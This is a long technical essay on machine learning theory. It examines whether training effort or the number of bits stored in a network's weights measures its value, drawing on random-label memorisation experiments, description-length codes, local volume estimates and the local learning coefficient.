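When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted the real labels before the random ones. Their accuracy on held-out examples peaked before they had fitted most of the training set, then declined as they fitted the random labels. Arpit and colleagues also measured the share of images for which they could find a change of at most 0.3 in each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, that altered the network's answer. This share rose sharply as the network moved from fitting the real labels to fitting the random ones. A count of training steps can therefore include steps that lowered the network's value as well as steps that raised it.

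Regularisers are techniques for discouraging memorisation. Weight decay pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each step, dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the photographs, such as crops. Zhang and colleagues found that regularisers mattered less than theory had suggested. Random crops and weight decay raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. They also did not reliably prevent memorisation. On ImageNet, the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay. The one exception on CIFAR-10 was AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay.

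Arpit and colleagues tried each technique at many strengths and were more positive about them. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with training on deliberately perturbed images. At suitable strengths, it greatly reduced the network's fit to random labels while leaving its accuracy on real data almost unchanged. A close fit is therefore some evidence that the labels contain a pattern if the network was trained with strong dropout, but hardly any evidence otherwise.

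### How researchers read the result now

The experiments are ten years old and the networks are tiny by current standards, but nobody in the recent literature seems to doubt the finding. Researchers disagree about what it means for theory.

In 2016 the usual explanation of why a trained network works on new data was that its training procedure could produce only a limited range of functions. If that range is small relative to the number of examples, training error and test error will probably be close. A large network can represent an enormous range of functions, but theorists hoped that gradient descent reached only a small and simple part of it. The experiment ended that hope, because a procedure that can fit whatever labels it receives does not have a small range. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the old theorems remain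 true. Their conditions don't hold for these networks, but a procedure can still work without a guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws a similarly limited conclusion, that bounds based on a network's design alone are usually too weak.

Bounds that also use properties of the trained weights were still possible, and theorists soon proposed several. In *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, LawrenceC recounts how Nagarajan and Kolter tested some of these in 2019. As they added training examples, the networks' test error fell, but the bounds on it rose.

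The main dissent comes from Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, who argues that the result never required new theory. He reproduces it with much simpler models, including a polynomial with 150 powers of x and a penalty that grows with the power. The polynomial fits smooth data with a smooth curve and uses its higher powers only when it has to, as it does for pure noise. Wilson also cites a long-established bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

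test error ≤ training error + √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ).

P(h) is the weight given to each possible trained network h before anyone sees the data, and n is the number of examples. If shorter descriptions get more weight, a network that compresses to few bits has a low bound on its test error. One such bound, which holds with 95% probability, puts test error on CIFAR-10 at no more than 16.6%. A network that has fitted 50,000 random labels almost certainly cannot be compressed much below the length of those labels, and at that length the bound exceeds 100%.

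Sterkenburg and colleagues are unconvinced by explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual networks. They argue that the length of a network's description depends on the code, and that calling networks with short descriptions simple does not explain why they should predict well. Wilson's bound is a theorem that holds for any code fixed in advance, whether or not short descriptions are called simple. But it does not explain why networks trained on real photographs have short descriptions in the codes people happen to use, so the critics seem to be right that something is missing. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see the field moving away from worst-case guarantees altogether, towards predicting how training typically goes.

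The most useful result of this work for measuring value is a test that Zhang and colleagues added in a 2021 version of their paper, which Wilson quotes. A proposed measure of how well a network will do on new data cannot be a good one if it comes out the same for true and random labels. They had theories of learning in mind, but the test applies equally well to training effort.

### The counterexample as an argument

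If training effort measured value, then of two networks with the same design and training method, the one that took more effort would be worth at least as much. The two Inception networks in the table show otherwise:

1. They have the same design and the same number of weights, and Zhang and colleagues trained them on the same photographs, by the same method and with the same settings. Only the labels differ.
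2. The network with random labels took at least as much training effort to fit them.
3. Both networks fit their training labels equally well, at 100%.
4. On new photographs, the network trained on true labels is right 85.75% of the time. The one trained on random labels is right 9.78% of the time, which is no better than chance.
5. For the purpose of labelling new photographs, the network that took at least as much effort is therefore worth far less.
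6. So training effort does not suffice for value, even together with a perfect fit to the training data.

The second premise holds for computation and for training steps, because each step takes the same amount of computation in both runs and random labels need more steps. It also holds for bits of optimisation, which are equal for the two networks. A defender of effort could reply that only unavoidable work should count, and that gradient descent wastes most of its work on random labels, since the construction with 2n + d weights fits them with little computation. But this is Bennett's logical depth again, and applying it requires knowing the least computation needed to reach each result, which can't be found in training logs.

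The fourth premise holds whether the new photographs have true labels or random ones. The random training labels gave the network no information about the true labels, and no network can predict labels drawn at random. The premise also holds if we judge the network by test loss, because answers unrelated to the labels cannot beat giving every class an equal probability.

Effort is still necessary. An untrained network also labels photographs at chance, and one of the two networks reached 85.75% only through training. The argument also leaves open how closely effort and value are related on useful data. A developer who trains only on accurate, informative examples might reasonably treat a larger training budget as a sign of a better network. However, real datasets usually contain some wrong labels, and the experiments with partly random labels suggest that some of the later steps in a long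 run will go toward fitting those.

### What if someone needs exactly those labels?

Suppose a researcher randomly assigned 50,000 photographs to ten groups and then lost the list of assignments. The Inception network that memorised the list can reproduce it without error, while the network trained on true labels is no help. For this researcher, the network trained on random labels is therefore more valuable, which reverses the usual ranking.

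Yet effort doesn't measure the network's value here either. The researcher needs the list of labels, and a file containing it would take up about 21 kilobytes and require no training. If the photographs are no longer in their original order, the file can store a 64-bit fingerprint of each one beside its label, which brings it to about 420 kilobytes. The network's weights, at 32 bits each, take up 6.6 megabytes. Whoever trained the network must also have had the list and could have kept a copy. Training therefore added very little to the list's value.

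The objection is stronger for facts that people want a network to store. Zhang and colleagues suspected that successful networks memorise a great deal, and that this may be part of a good strategy for natural tasks. No rule predicts a stranger's telephone number, so a network can only give the right one if it has memorised it. But memorising 50,000 invented numbers would take about as much effort as memorising 50,000 real ones, and only the real ones would be useful for making calls.

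## Is a network trained on random labels useless?

The random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are of no use for anything else, but they were attached to real photographs, which have structure regardless of their labels. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, for example, and edges continue for some distance. A network might learn some of this structure while memorising the labels, and it might then learn another task faster. The counterexample would still hold for labelling new photographs, but the network would not be worthless.

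### Pretraining on random labels

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a network on photographs with random labels, replaced its output layer with a new one, and continued training on different photographs with either true labels or new random ones. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design from scratch on the second set.

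The researchers' opening example used VGG16, a standard image-recognition network. They pretrained one copy on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels from five made-up classes, then trained it on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images. It fitted the second set faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. With true labels, however, it ended with lower accuracy on test images, which the researchers noted but did not investigate.

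Larger weights could explain the faster training. Cross-entropy loss tends to make weights grow during training, and this can have the same effect on later training as a higher learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each correction. An engineer could get the same benefit by raising the learning rate. Maennel and colleagues therefore scaled the weights in each layer of VGG16 back to their original overall size before the second stage, and the network still learned faster. They also avoided data augmentation, because giving several crops of a photograph the same random label would teach the network that the crops belong together.

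The pretraining itself took 120 passes through 20,000 images, as much work as 96 passes through the second set. The networks then trained on the second set for 200 passes, so for that one task, pretraining would have to save almost half the later training to make up for the work it took. Somebody who receives the weights already trained, or uses them for many tasks, benefits from a much smaller saving.

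### How random labels can shape useful weights

The explanation starts with the first layer, which consists of small pattern detectors called filters. A typical filter processes a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, each with three colour values, so the patch and the filter are each a list of 27 numbers.

Patches from photographs vary much more in some ways than in others. All nine pixels in a patch often brighten or darken together, whereas a chequerboard pattern is rare. The principal components are the independent directions of variation, ordered by how much the data spreads along them. Untrained filters have no preferred direction because their weights are random. During training, each correction to a filter is a weighted sum of the patches it has processed, so the corrections are largest in the directions in which patches vary most.

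Maennel and colleagues prove that, with random labels, the filters end up with the same principal components as the patches. Let x be a patch and w a filter from the trained first layer, both averaging zero, and let Σₓ and Σ_w be their covariance matrices, which record how much each spreads in every direction. If v is a principal component of the patches, then

Σₓv = σ²v and Σ_w v = τ²v,

where σ is the spread of the patches along v and τ the spread of the filters.

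The proof relies on symmetry and assumes that the patches follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. Suppose we reverse the sign of every patch along one principal component. The distributions of the patches and the initial weights stay the same, and the random labels cannot break the symmetry because they have no connection with the patches. Training must therefore produce the same distribution of filters as before. If the filters' weights along this component tended to rise and fall with those along another, the reversal would make one rise as the other fell, which would change the distribution. So the filters must vary independently along the same directions as the patches.

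Real patches are not Gaussian, but Maennel and colleagues found close alignment on CIFAR-10 with both random and true labels. They suggest that it also occurs with true labels because almost nothing about the content of a whole photograph can be learned from a patch of nine pixels. The proof does not determine how much the filters spread in each direction. In the experiments, this spread, τ, first rose with the data's spread, σ, and then fell. The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that training moves the weights faster along directions where the data varies more, but limits the very strongest directions so that they do not dominate the rest.

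To test whether alignment causes the faster learning, the researchers trained a small network on random labels, measured only the covariance of its filters, and drew new random filters with the same covariance. Starting from these new filters gave almost all the benefit of pretraining, so the details of individual filters, which might hold traces of the memorised labels, hardly mattered.

They then skipped pretraining and calculated the initial filters for a network with three convolutional layers (layers made of filters). They calculated the first layer's filters from the principal components of the images, passed the images through that layer, calculated the second layer's filters from the output, and did the same for the third. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training with true labels from these starting points.

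| Layers with calculated filters | After 100 training steps | After 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 55% |
| First and second | 37% | 56% |
| All three | 40% | 56% |

Calculating the weights of all three layers worked as well as transferring them from a network pretrained on random labels. The benefit was large early in training and small after 1,000 steps. It came entirely from the photographs, since the calculation uses no labels. In Bennett's terms, most of the pretraining was avoidable work.

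### When pretraining hurts

In another example, pretraining made VGG16 learn the second task more slowly than it did from scratch. This example used 50 made-up classes instead of five, slightly larger initial weights, a slightly lower learning rate and fewer passes.

Maennel and colleagues attribute the harm to the later layers, which specialise in the memorised labels. After the harmful pretraining, many units in these layers output a value above zero for only a few images, and when the task changed, their activity could fall abruptly and never recover. A unit that always outputs zero contributes nothing and receives no corrections, so the network has less capacity for the new task. In a simpler network, widening one of the later layers from 64 units to 1,024 reduced the harm.

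The two VGG16 examples differed in several settings, so they do not show which one caused the different results. In the NeurIPS reviews of *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), one reviewer complained that the paper did not specify precisely when pretraining helps and when it hurts. Another pointed out that the formal analysis covers only the first layer and leaves open how alignment and specialisation trade off in deeper layers.

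Maennel and colleagues also trained 3,120 networks with varied settings, some of them from scratch for comparison. They conclude that pretraining on random labels very often speeds up later training and rarely slows it down. That seems reasonable for CIFAR-10 but too favourable for ImageNet. In one of the two groups of ImageNet experiments, only ResNet18 learned faster after pretraining. It was also the only design whose weights they had not shrunk back, so the benefit may come from the change in effective learning rate.

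The value of pretraining for a later task can therefore be negative, which training effort never is.

### What the inner layers still contain

A network might also contain useful information about its original task that its output layer fails to use. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for such information in networks trained on data where each label had a 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% chance of being replaced with a random one. They used several network designs and datasets, including perceptrons on handwritten digits and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

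They then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses the outputs of one inner layer. For each class, the probe takes the layer's outputs for all training images with that label and finds the subspace, a flat slice through the space of possible outputs, that contains 99% of their variation. It assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's output. The probe used the same corrupted labels as the network in the main experiment, and the true training labels in a second version. The table gives test accuracy when each label had an 80% chance of being replaced. The probe's accuracy is calculated from the published differences.

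| Network and data | Network itself | Probe with corrupted labels | Probe with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, handwritten digits | 32.1% | 83.4% | 95.8% |
| Convolutional network, pictures of clothing | 25.6% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3.4% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

These figures are for the best layer of each network, which Ketha and Ramaswamy chose by test accuracy, so they slightly overstate the probe's performance. The difference is still large for the digits and the clothing.

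However, the corrupted labels in this experiment still carried some information about the true classes. A random replacement is sometimes the true label, so with ten classes 28% of the labels were still correct, while each of the nine wrong classes received only 8%. The true class was therefore still the most common label among images of each class. A probe that pools thousands of images can use this pattern, whereas the network has gone on to fit every individual label, including the wrong ones.

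When Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced all the labels at random, this majority disappeared. The networks performed at chance, but probes built with the true labels still reached 95% on the digits and 69% on the clothing. The information about which image belongs to which class came from the true labels, which the networks were never trained on. The networks supplied only an arrangement of the images in which the classes were easy to separate. Trying the same probe on untrained weights would show whether training had produced that arrangement.

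Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks on corrupted labels, then used the true labels to build probes on their inner layers. Untrained networks label images at chance, but probes on their inner layers do much better, since random weights can mix the pixels and still give similar images similar outputs. The probe did better on the trained network than on the untrained one in at least one layer of every model they tested. Training on corrupted labels had apparently improved how the network arranged the images.

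The comparison is less favourable when the probe has to use corrupted labels. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), the best layer of the trained network was usually better than that of the untrained one. The exceptions at 80% replacement included the perceptrons on digits and on CIFAR-10. So the probe scored higher on an untrained perceptron than the 83.4% in the table, which looks like the most impressive evidence of hidden value. In ResNet-18, at high rates of replacement, probes on some early layers were more accurate before training than the network itself was at any point during training. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that the large number of outputs in these layers, 16,384, may partly explain this.

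The follow-up also shows that a short calculation can put the hidden information to use. Ketha and Ramaswamy used only the corrupted labels to calculate the main direction of the last inner layer's outputs for each class, then replaced the network's output weights with these directions. In most cases, this immediately and significantly improved test accuracy in the later part of training, although ResNet-18 sometimes got worse. When they made the substitution partway through and then continued ordinary training, the further training often undid some of the improvement in accuracy.

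### Random ingredients, structured data

Photographs with random labels combine structure with noise, but structure can also come from purely random ingredients. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, argues mathematically that random bits become more valuable for pretraining after passing through a randomly chosen computer program.

Both the bits and the program are random here, and the structure comes from the computation. For example, a program that prints its input twice turns 0110 into 01100110. A network can learn to predict the second half of such strings from the first, but it can't do better than guessing on the original bits. Other programs produce other patterns, and a network trained on the outputs of many programs might learn to recognise patterns that also occur in real data.

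Bloem shows that, under controlled conditions, feeding the output through another random program makes it richer still, meaning closer to the universal distribution. This is essentially the distribution of outputs from Bennett's monkey typing random programs. One possible program copies its input, so an extra round can still produce anything that the earlier rounds could. Repeating the process does not always reach the universal distribution, and the argument does not establish how much a given network would gain on a given real task.

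Random labels contain no pattern for a network to learn, because they were drawn independently of the photographs and of each other. Calling data "random" is not specific enough without saying which parts were drawn independently and what was done to them before training.

### Choosing the control

How random labels are drawn affects whether they carry information about the images. An experimenter who wants every label to be wrong might draw only from the classes the image does not belong to. Stephenson, Ganesh and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* that such labels carry information, because a photograph labelled "frog" is then certainly not a frog. With ten classes, each label rules out one possibility, which provides log₂(10/9), or about 0.15, bits of information.

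Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, saw the effect in small networks trained on handwritten digits. When every training label was wrong, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A network that is wrong this reliably has learned something about the digits. Labels drawn from all ten classes, or shuffled among all the images, did not have this effect. Zhang and colleagues drew their labels from all the classes, so this problem does not affect their counterexample.

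Randomizing the labels leaves the structure of the photographs intact. To remove it, an experimenter can replace the photographs with Gaussian noise, drawing every pixel value independently, and keep the random labels. Noise centred on zero spreads equally in every direction, so it has no preferred principal components. By Maennel and colleagues' proof, the trained filters cannot have any either, so their covariance matrix remains a multiple of the identity matrix. Once the experimenter shrinks the weights back to their original size, the first layer should have none of the statistical advantage that sped up learning in the other experiments.

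Deeper layers could still differ from untrained ones, but probably for the worse, since memorising noise may also leave inactive units. If so, a network trained on pure noise would be about as useful for a later task as untrained weights, or less so. This is only a prediction, because all of Maennel and colleagues' transfer experiments used natural images, and Ketha and Ramaswamy did not study corrupted inputs.

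Any of these tests needs untrained weights as a baseline, because a probe or a later round of training can get good results even from untrained weights. Comparing pairs of networks with the same design separates the possible sources of value.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Noise with random labels, against untrained weights | The effect of training when there is nothing general to learn |
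| Photographs with random labels, against noise with random labels | What the network gained from the structure of photographs |
| Photographs with true labels, against photographs with random labels | What it gained from the relation between photographs and labels |

An experimenter should also record how much computation each run uses, because the noise control may take less training. The comparison would be fair if the shorter run continued until both had used the same amount.

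### How much of the counterexample survives?

A network trained on random labels is useless for labelling new photographs. It is right only one time in ten, and a probe can recover the true classes from it only by using true labels from elsewhere.

A network trained on random labels can still have some value. Its early layers can help it learn another image task faster, at least on CIFAR-10. But pretraining on random labels sometimes slowed later learning, so training does not always leave something useful behind. Where it helped, filters calculated directly from the images worked just as well. The benefit depended on structure in the photographs, and the effort spent memorising the labels does not measure how much of that structure the weights contain.

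Noise images with random labels would make a stronger counterexample, because neither the inputs nor the labels contain anything general to learn. But until someone runs the transfer experiment, the claim that weights trained on them are no better than untrained ones rests on a proof about the first layer. Learned content is what training has put into the weights that is relevant to data beyond the training examples. Any measure of it should allow a score above zero for a network trained on photographs with random labels, without counting the 50,000 labels the network has memorised.

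## Do the bits stored in the weights separate structure from noise?

One candidate measure is the number of bits that training has stored in the weights. The size of the weights file can't provide this number because it is the same whatever the network has learned. Many digits in the file make no difference to the network's answers, and a sensible count would leave them out. For example, if an engineer can change the fifth decimal place of a weight without affecting the answers, that decimal place holds nothing the network has learned.

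### Codes that allow for imprecise weights

The variational code leaves out such digits. Before looking at the labels, the sender and receiver agree on a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, such as a bell curve centred on zero for each one. Training then produces another bell curve for each weight instead of a single number. Its centre is the best value, and its width is the error that the network can tolerate. The code length is

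KL(β ‖ α) + E[ −Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ],

where α is the prior, β is the distribution after training, and E stands for the average over sets of weights θ drawn from β. The sum over labels is the usual loss, here averaged over noisy weights. KL(β ‖ α) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)). It is the cost of the weights, and it is zero if training leaves their distribution unchanged.

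The bits-back argument explains this code length. For a single weight, the sender uses a string of bits, which can be part of another message, to pick a value θ from β, and transmits θ with the code for the prior α. At a precision of δ, this takes −log₂(α(θ)δ) bits. The sender then transmits the labels, using the network with that weight. After decoding the labels, the receiver can repeat the training, obtain β, and work out which string the sender used to pick θ. The receiver therefore recovers another −log₂(β(θ)δ) bits in addition to the labels. Subtracting these from the bits used to send θ leaves log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), which doesn't depend on δ. In a two-part code, the sender has to choose a precision, and a finer one makes the message longer.

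Blier and Ollivier used a prior with a standard deviation of 0.05, under which a weight centred on 0.05 with a tolerance of 0.005 takes 3.3 bits to encode. Making the tolerance ten times smaller raises this to 6.6 bits, and moving the centre to 0.1 instead raises it to 5.5. A weight whose distribution matches the prior needs no bits. Variational training minimises the total code length, so it makes a weight more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight.

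### True labels and random ones

Blier and Ollivier tested this on MNIST, whose 60,000 training labels take about 199,300 bits to send without a network. They used a perceptron with three hidden layers of 200 units, which can fit random labels under ordinary training. With variational training on the true labels, the code became shorter than 199,300 bits, and half of it encoded the weights. With random labels, the code ended up as long as it would be with blind guessing, and the weights held no information.

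This appears to give the separation we want, with bits for structure and none for noise, but the variational network had memorised none of the random labels, because storing one takes at least as many bits as it saves. The result therefore doesn't measure a network that has memorised random labels. Blier and Ollivier conclude that the parameters contain no information and that no learning has occurred. That is right for their variational network, but not for the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which reproduce their random labels and so must store them somewhere.

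A counting argument in the same paper shows how many bits the weights must hold. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, so most long strings have no short program. If someone draws n labels at random from K classes, the probability that any code can send them in fewer than n log₂ K − δ − 1 bits is at most 2⁻ᵟ. For 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels and δ = 20, the probability is less than one in a million that any code needs fewer than about 166,075 bits. Sending the weights of a memorising network, followed by the labels, is one way to code the labels. The labels need almost no extra bits once the receiver has the network, so the weights must account for nearly all of the 166,000 bits, however well someone compresses them.

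The network trained on true labels has a much shorter description than the one that memorised random labels. Blier and Ollivier's prequential code can convey the first network in 45,300 bits to someone who has the photographs and the training program. The second takes nearly four times as many bits to convey to the same person.

Neither count reflects the value of what a network learns about the photographs themselves, such as the useful filters in Maennel and colleagues' experiments. When labels are random, the variational training objective would not favor those filters, because they add bits to the description of the weights without reducing the bits needed to encode the labels.

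### Why the codes give such different lengths

The variational and prequential codes describe the same labels, and both include the bits attributable to the network. The table gives the code lengths Blier and Ollivier report, in bits, and the test accuracy of the network used for each code.

| Code | MNIST labels | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
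| Variational | 24,100 | 95.5% | 89,000 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4,050 | 99.5% | 34,600 | 93.3% |

Another table in the paper gives slightly better variational results, with 22,200 bits and 98.2% accuracy for MNIST and 66.5% accuracy for CIFAR-10. With switching, the sender encodes each block of labels using whichever of several networks predicts it best, and tells the receiver which one. This avoids most of the extra bits a large network would need early in training, when it still predicts poorly.

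The variational code for MNIST is about six times as long as the prequential one, even though variational training directly minimises its own code length and ordinary training does not. Blier and Ollivier call this an open problem and suggest several causes. Training may fail to find the best bell curves, or bell curves may be the wrong shape. For example, if raising one weight does no harm as long as another falls by the same amount, separate bell curves cannot express this, so the code must use extra bits to specify both weights precisely. The ideal version of the code, which averages the predictions of all possible weights under the prior, may also be longer than the prequential code. They think the choice of prior matters less, because several priors gave similar results.

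Classical theory would not have predicted the gap. For simple statistical models with d parameters and n examples, the main codes all give a length of about nH + (d/2) log₂ n, where H is the unavoidable uncertainty per label. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 labels, (d/2) log₂ n is 7.8 million bits, or 47 times the length of the labels. The formula assumes, among other things, that every parameter has a distinct effect on the model's predictions, but many parameters in neural networks don't have one.

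Restricting training to a random slice through weight space is one way to see how few directions matter. Blier and Ollivier convert an earlier result of this kind into bits. A small image network needed only 290 adjustable numbers to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, and 2,900 to reach 70% on CIFAR-10. At 32 bits each, that is 9,280 and 92,800 bits, not counting the labels the network still gets wrong.

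A bit count for the weights is therefore an upper limit that depends heavily on the code. It can also be a poor guide to value. When Blier and Ollivier chose networks by variational code length, they got smaller networks that were less accurate on test images than ordinarily trained ones.

### A complex task with nothing to learn

It might seem that a perfect code would solve the problem. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, study this ideal case. They define the complexity of a labelled dataset D as

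C(D) = min over p of [ L(p) + K(p) ].

Here p is any computable rule that assigns probabilities to an input's label, L(p) is its total loss on the dataset, and K(p) is the length of the shortest program for it. The rule takes only one input at a time, so anything the examples have in common has to be in the program.

For N labels drawn at random from a set of |Y| classes, the complexity is typically close to N log |Y|, which is 166,100 bits for CIFAR-10. No labelling of that size can be much more complex. So even under a perfect code, the task with nothing to learn is about the most complex of all. Achille and colleagues describe it as a complex memorisation task but a trivial learning task, and they want a definition that reflects the difference.

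Their solution is to look at how the loss falls as the program is allowed to grow. With real labels, the first few bits go a long way, because a rule that recognises typical frogs shortens thousands of labels at once. After the program has captured everything that the examples share, each further bit can only store part of an individual label and saves just one bit of loss. The curve falls steeply and then becomes a straight line. With random labels it is a straight line from the start. A program of 33,200 bits can store 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels, for instance, and the remaining 40,000 still take 132,900. (This assumes some cheap way of telling which photograph is which.)

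The point where the straight line begins separates structure from noise, which is probably the clearest theoretical answer to this section's question. If bits of program are weighted slightly more than bits of loss, memorising a label never lowers the weighted total, but learning a real rule still does. Nobody can compute the curve in general, because there is no general method for finding shortest programs. Achille and colleagues use neural networks to calculate a substitute, which shows the expected steep fall and straight line on common datasets. With random labels, the loss falls in a straight line throughout. The curve therefore doesn't reveal the structure of the photographs either, because knowledge about photographs doesn't help to predict labels unrelated to them.

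### How much room there is around a network

The other way to count these bits is to measure how far the weights can move before the network behaves differently. Suppose one network has to return the first bit of any five-bit string, and another has to return an answer fixed in advance by a coin toss for each of the 32 possible strings. The first network can ignore four of its five inputs, so many of its weights can change without affecting its answers. The second has to get 32 unrelated answers right, so its weights can probably change less.

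In an informal experiment, three researchers trained small networks on these two tasks and compared what the inner layers kept of the input. They had expected the coin-toss networks to behave like lookup tables and resemble one another more closely. The first-bit networks seemed to discard more of the input, but the plots were too messy to support a conclusion. The team took the results as evidence against their theory and, perhaps more so, against the design of their experiment.

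The amount of room can be turned into a code length. Suppose a random draw of initial weights has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of behaving like the trained network. If a sender and receiver run the same random number generator, they get the same sequence of draws, so the sender only has to transmit the position of the first draw that behaves like the trained network. That position will be around 2ⁿ, which takes about n bits to write down. Nobody could carry out the search for a large n, but the code length is still well defined. It is also Yudkowsky's bits of optimisation, with the initial distribution as the default and imitation of the trained network as the objective.

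Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call this probability the local volume. They start from the trained weights and move in a straight line until the network's predictions diverge from the original ones by more than a set tolerance, usually 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) on average. Doing this in every direction marks out a region, and the local volume is the probability that the initial distribution assigns to it. The region leaves out more distant weights that behave the same way, such as those produced by reordering the network's units.

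Scherlis and Belrose can't try every direction, so they sample some at random, usually 100 or 1,000. But volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of distance. In a network with a million weights, a direction in which the weights can move 1% further counts for about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. A few directions in which the weights can move unusually far therefore decide the result, and a random sample almost certainly misses them. To find more of them, Scherlis and Belrose favour directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, then correct the result for this preference. They can guess these directions from the training records of Adam, a popular version of gradient descent.

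The volume estimates are very unlikely to be too high by a margin that matters, since the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ is at most one in 10¹⁰⁰. They may well be much too low, so the code lengths are upper limits, as with the other codes.

### What the volumes look like in practice

The largest network that Scherlis and Belrose measured was Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the probability of drawing it at random as 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is a code length of about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits per weight in an ordinary file. The estimate may be loose. Another possible reason is that the initial distribution produces mostly small weights, so a weight that has grown a lot during training gets a long code.

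They also measured checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. The local volume fell rapidly at first and then smoothly, so the code length rose throughout. One would expect this if the model keeps learning information that a random network lacks.

Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of ConvNeXt, a more recent image-recognition design, on CIFAR-10, each with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted its training images but did worse on new ones. At the end of training, it had a smaller local volume than the normal network, and therefore a longer code. The difference appeared even when they measured the volumes on clean training images, on which both networks behave alike.

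However, the poisoned network had the larger volume and the shorter code for much of the training, until about 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poison at first only slowed the network's learning, so it had learned less of everything. The order reversed at about the time the network's losses on the poison images and on ordinary new images diverged sharply.

Unlike a network trained on random labels, a poisoned network has true training labels, and its extra bits make it misclassify certain other images. For random labels, the counting argument gives a minimum code length. With any network within the tolerance, reproducing the memorised labels takes about 720 bits in total, so the code length of the region, measured on the training photographs, must be at least about 165,000 bits. But this minimum may not be enough to tell which of two networks has the longer code, because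 the estimates for ConvNeXt are in the millions of bits.

Most of those millions of bits depend on the tolerance. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume is roughly proportional to the tolerance raised to the power of half the number of weights. For ConvNeXt, which has 3.4 million weights, a tolerance ten times stricter therefore adds about 5.6 million bits, 34 times the length of all the CIFAR-10 labels. The absolute number of bits means little, so only differences between networks of the same design, measured at the same tolerance, seem worth interpreting.

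### The local learning coefficient

A related measure deals with the tolerance by asking how quickly the volume shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider weights at a minimum of the loss and the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε higher. For small ε, and ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Each time the tolerance is halved, it takes λ more bits to specify the region. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the minimum is an ordinary bowl and λ is 1. With the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the minimum is much flatter and λ is 1/4, so halving the tolerance reduces the volume by only 16%. For d weights in an ordinary bowl, λ is d/2. Neural networks have flat directions, which can make it much lower.

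The coefficient also replaces d/2 in the classical formula for code length, which might explain why counting all the weights gives absurd results. Unlike Steiner's measure of how far the weights have narrowed, it isn't affected by rescaling the layers, because it doesn't change under smooth, reversible changes of coordinates.

Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and measuring the average rise in training loss. They multiply this rise by n / ln n, where n is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, an average rise of 0.1 nats gives an estimate of about 460.

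They then trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different settings. With higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum (a setting that carries part of each correction over to the next step), the coefficient was lower and test accuracy was higher. Most of the networks had a training loss close to zero, so training loss could not have distinguished them, but the ones that needed fewer bits did better on new photographs.

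The coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss on new data, and a network that has memorised random labels is not at such a minimum. Shrinking its output weights slightly would make it less confident and reduce its loss on new random labels. Strictly speaking, the coefficient is undefined for this network, but an engineer could still calculate the practical estimate, which uses the training loss.

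The formula gives the code length of n labels as about nL + λ ln n nats, where L is the training loss. For 50,000 random labels, the total cannot be below about 115,100 nats, so if L is close to zero, λ must be at least about 10,600. True labels can be encoded in far fewer nats, so they impose no such minimum, and one would expect the network that memorises random labels to have the higher λ. This rough estimate comes from the formula, which is exact only for very large datasets, and not from an experiment.

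### When more bits mean less value

The comparisons so far point in different directions.

| Comparison | Which takes more bits | Which does better on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 31M, early and late in training | Late | Late |
| ConvNeXt, clean and poisoned, for much of the first 30,000 steps | Clean | Clean |
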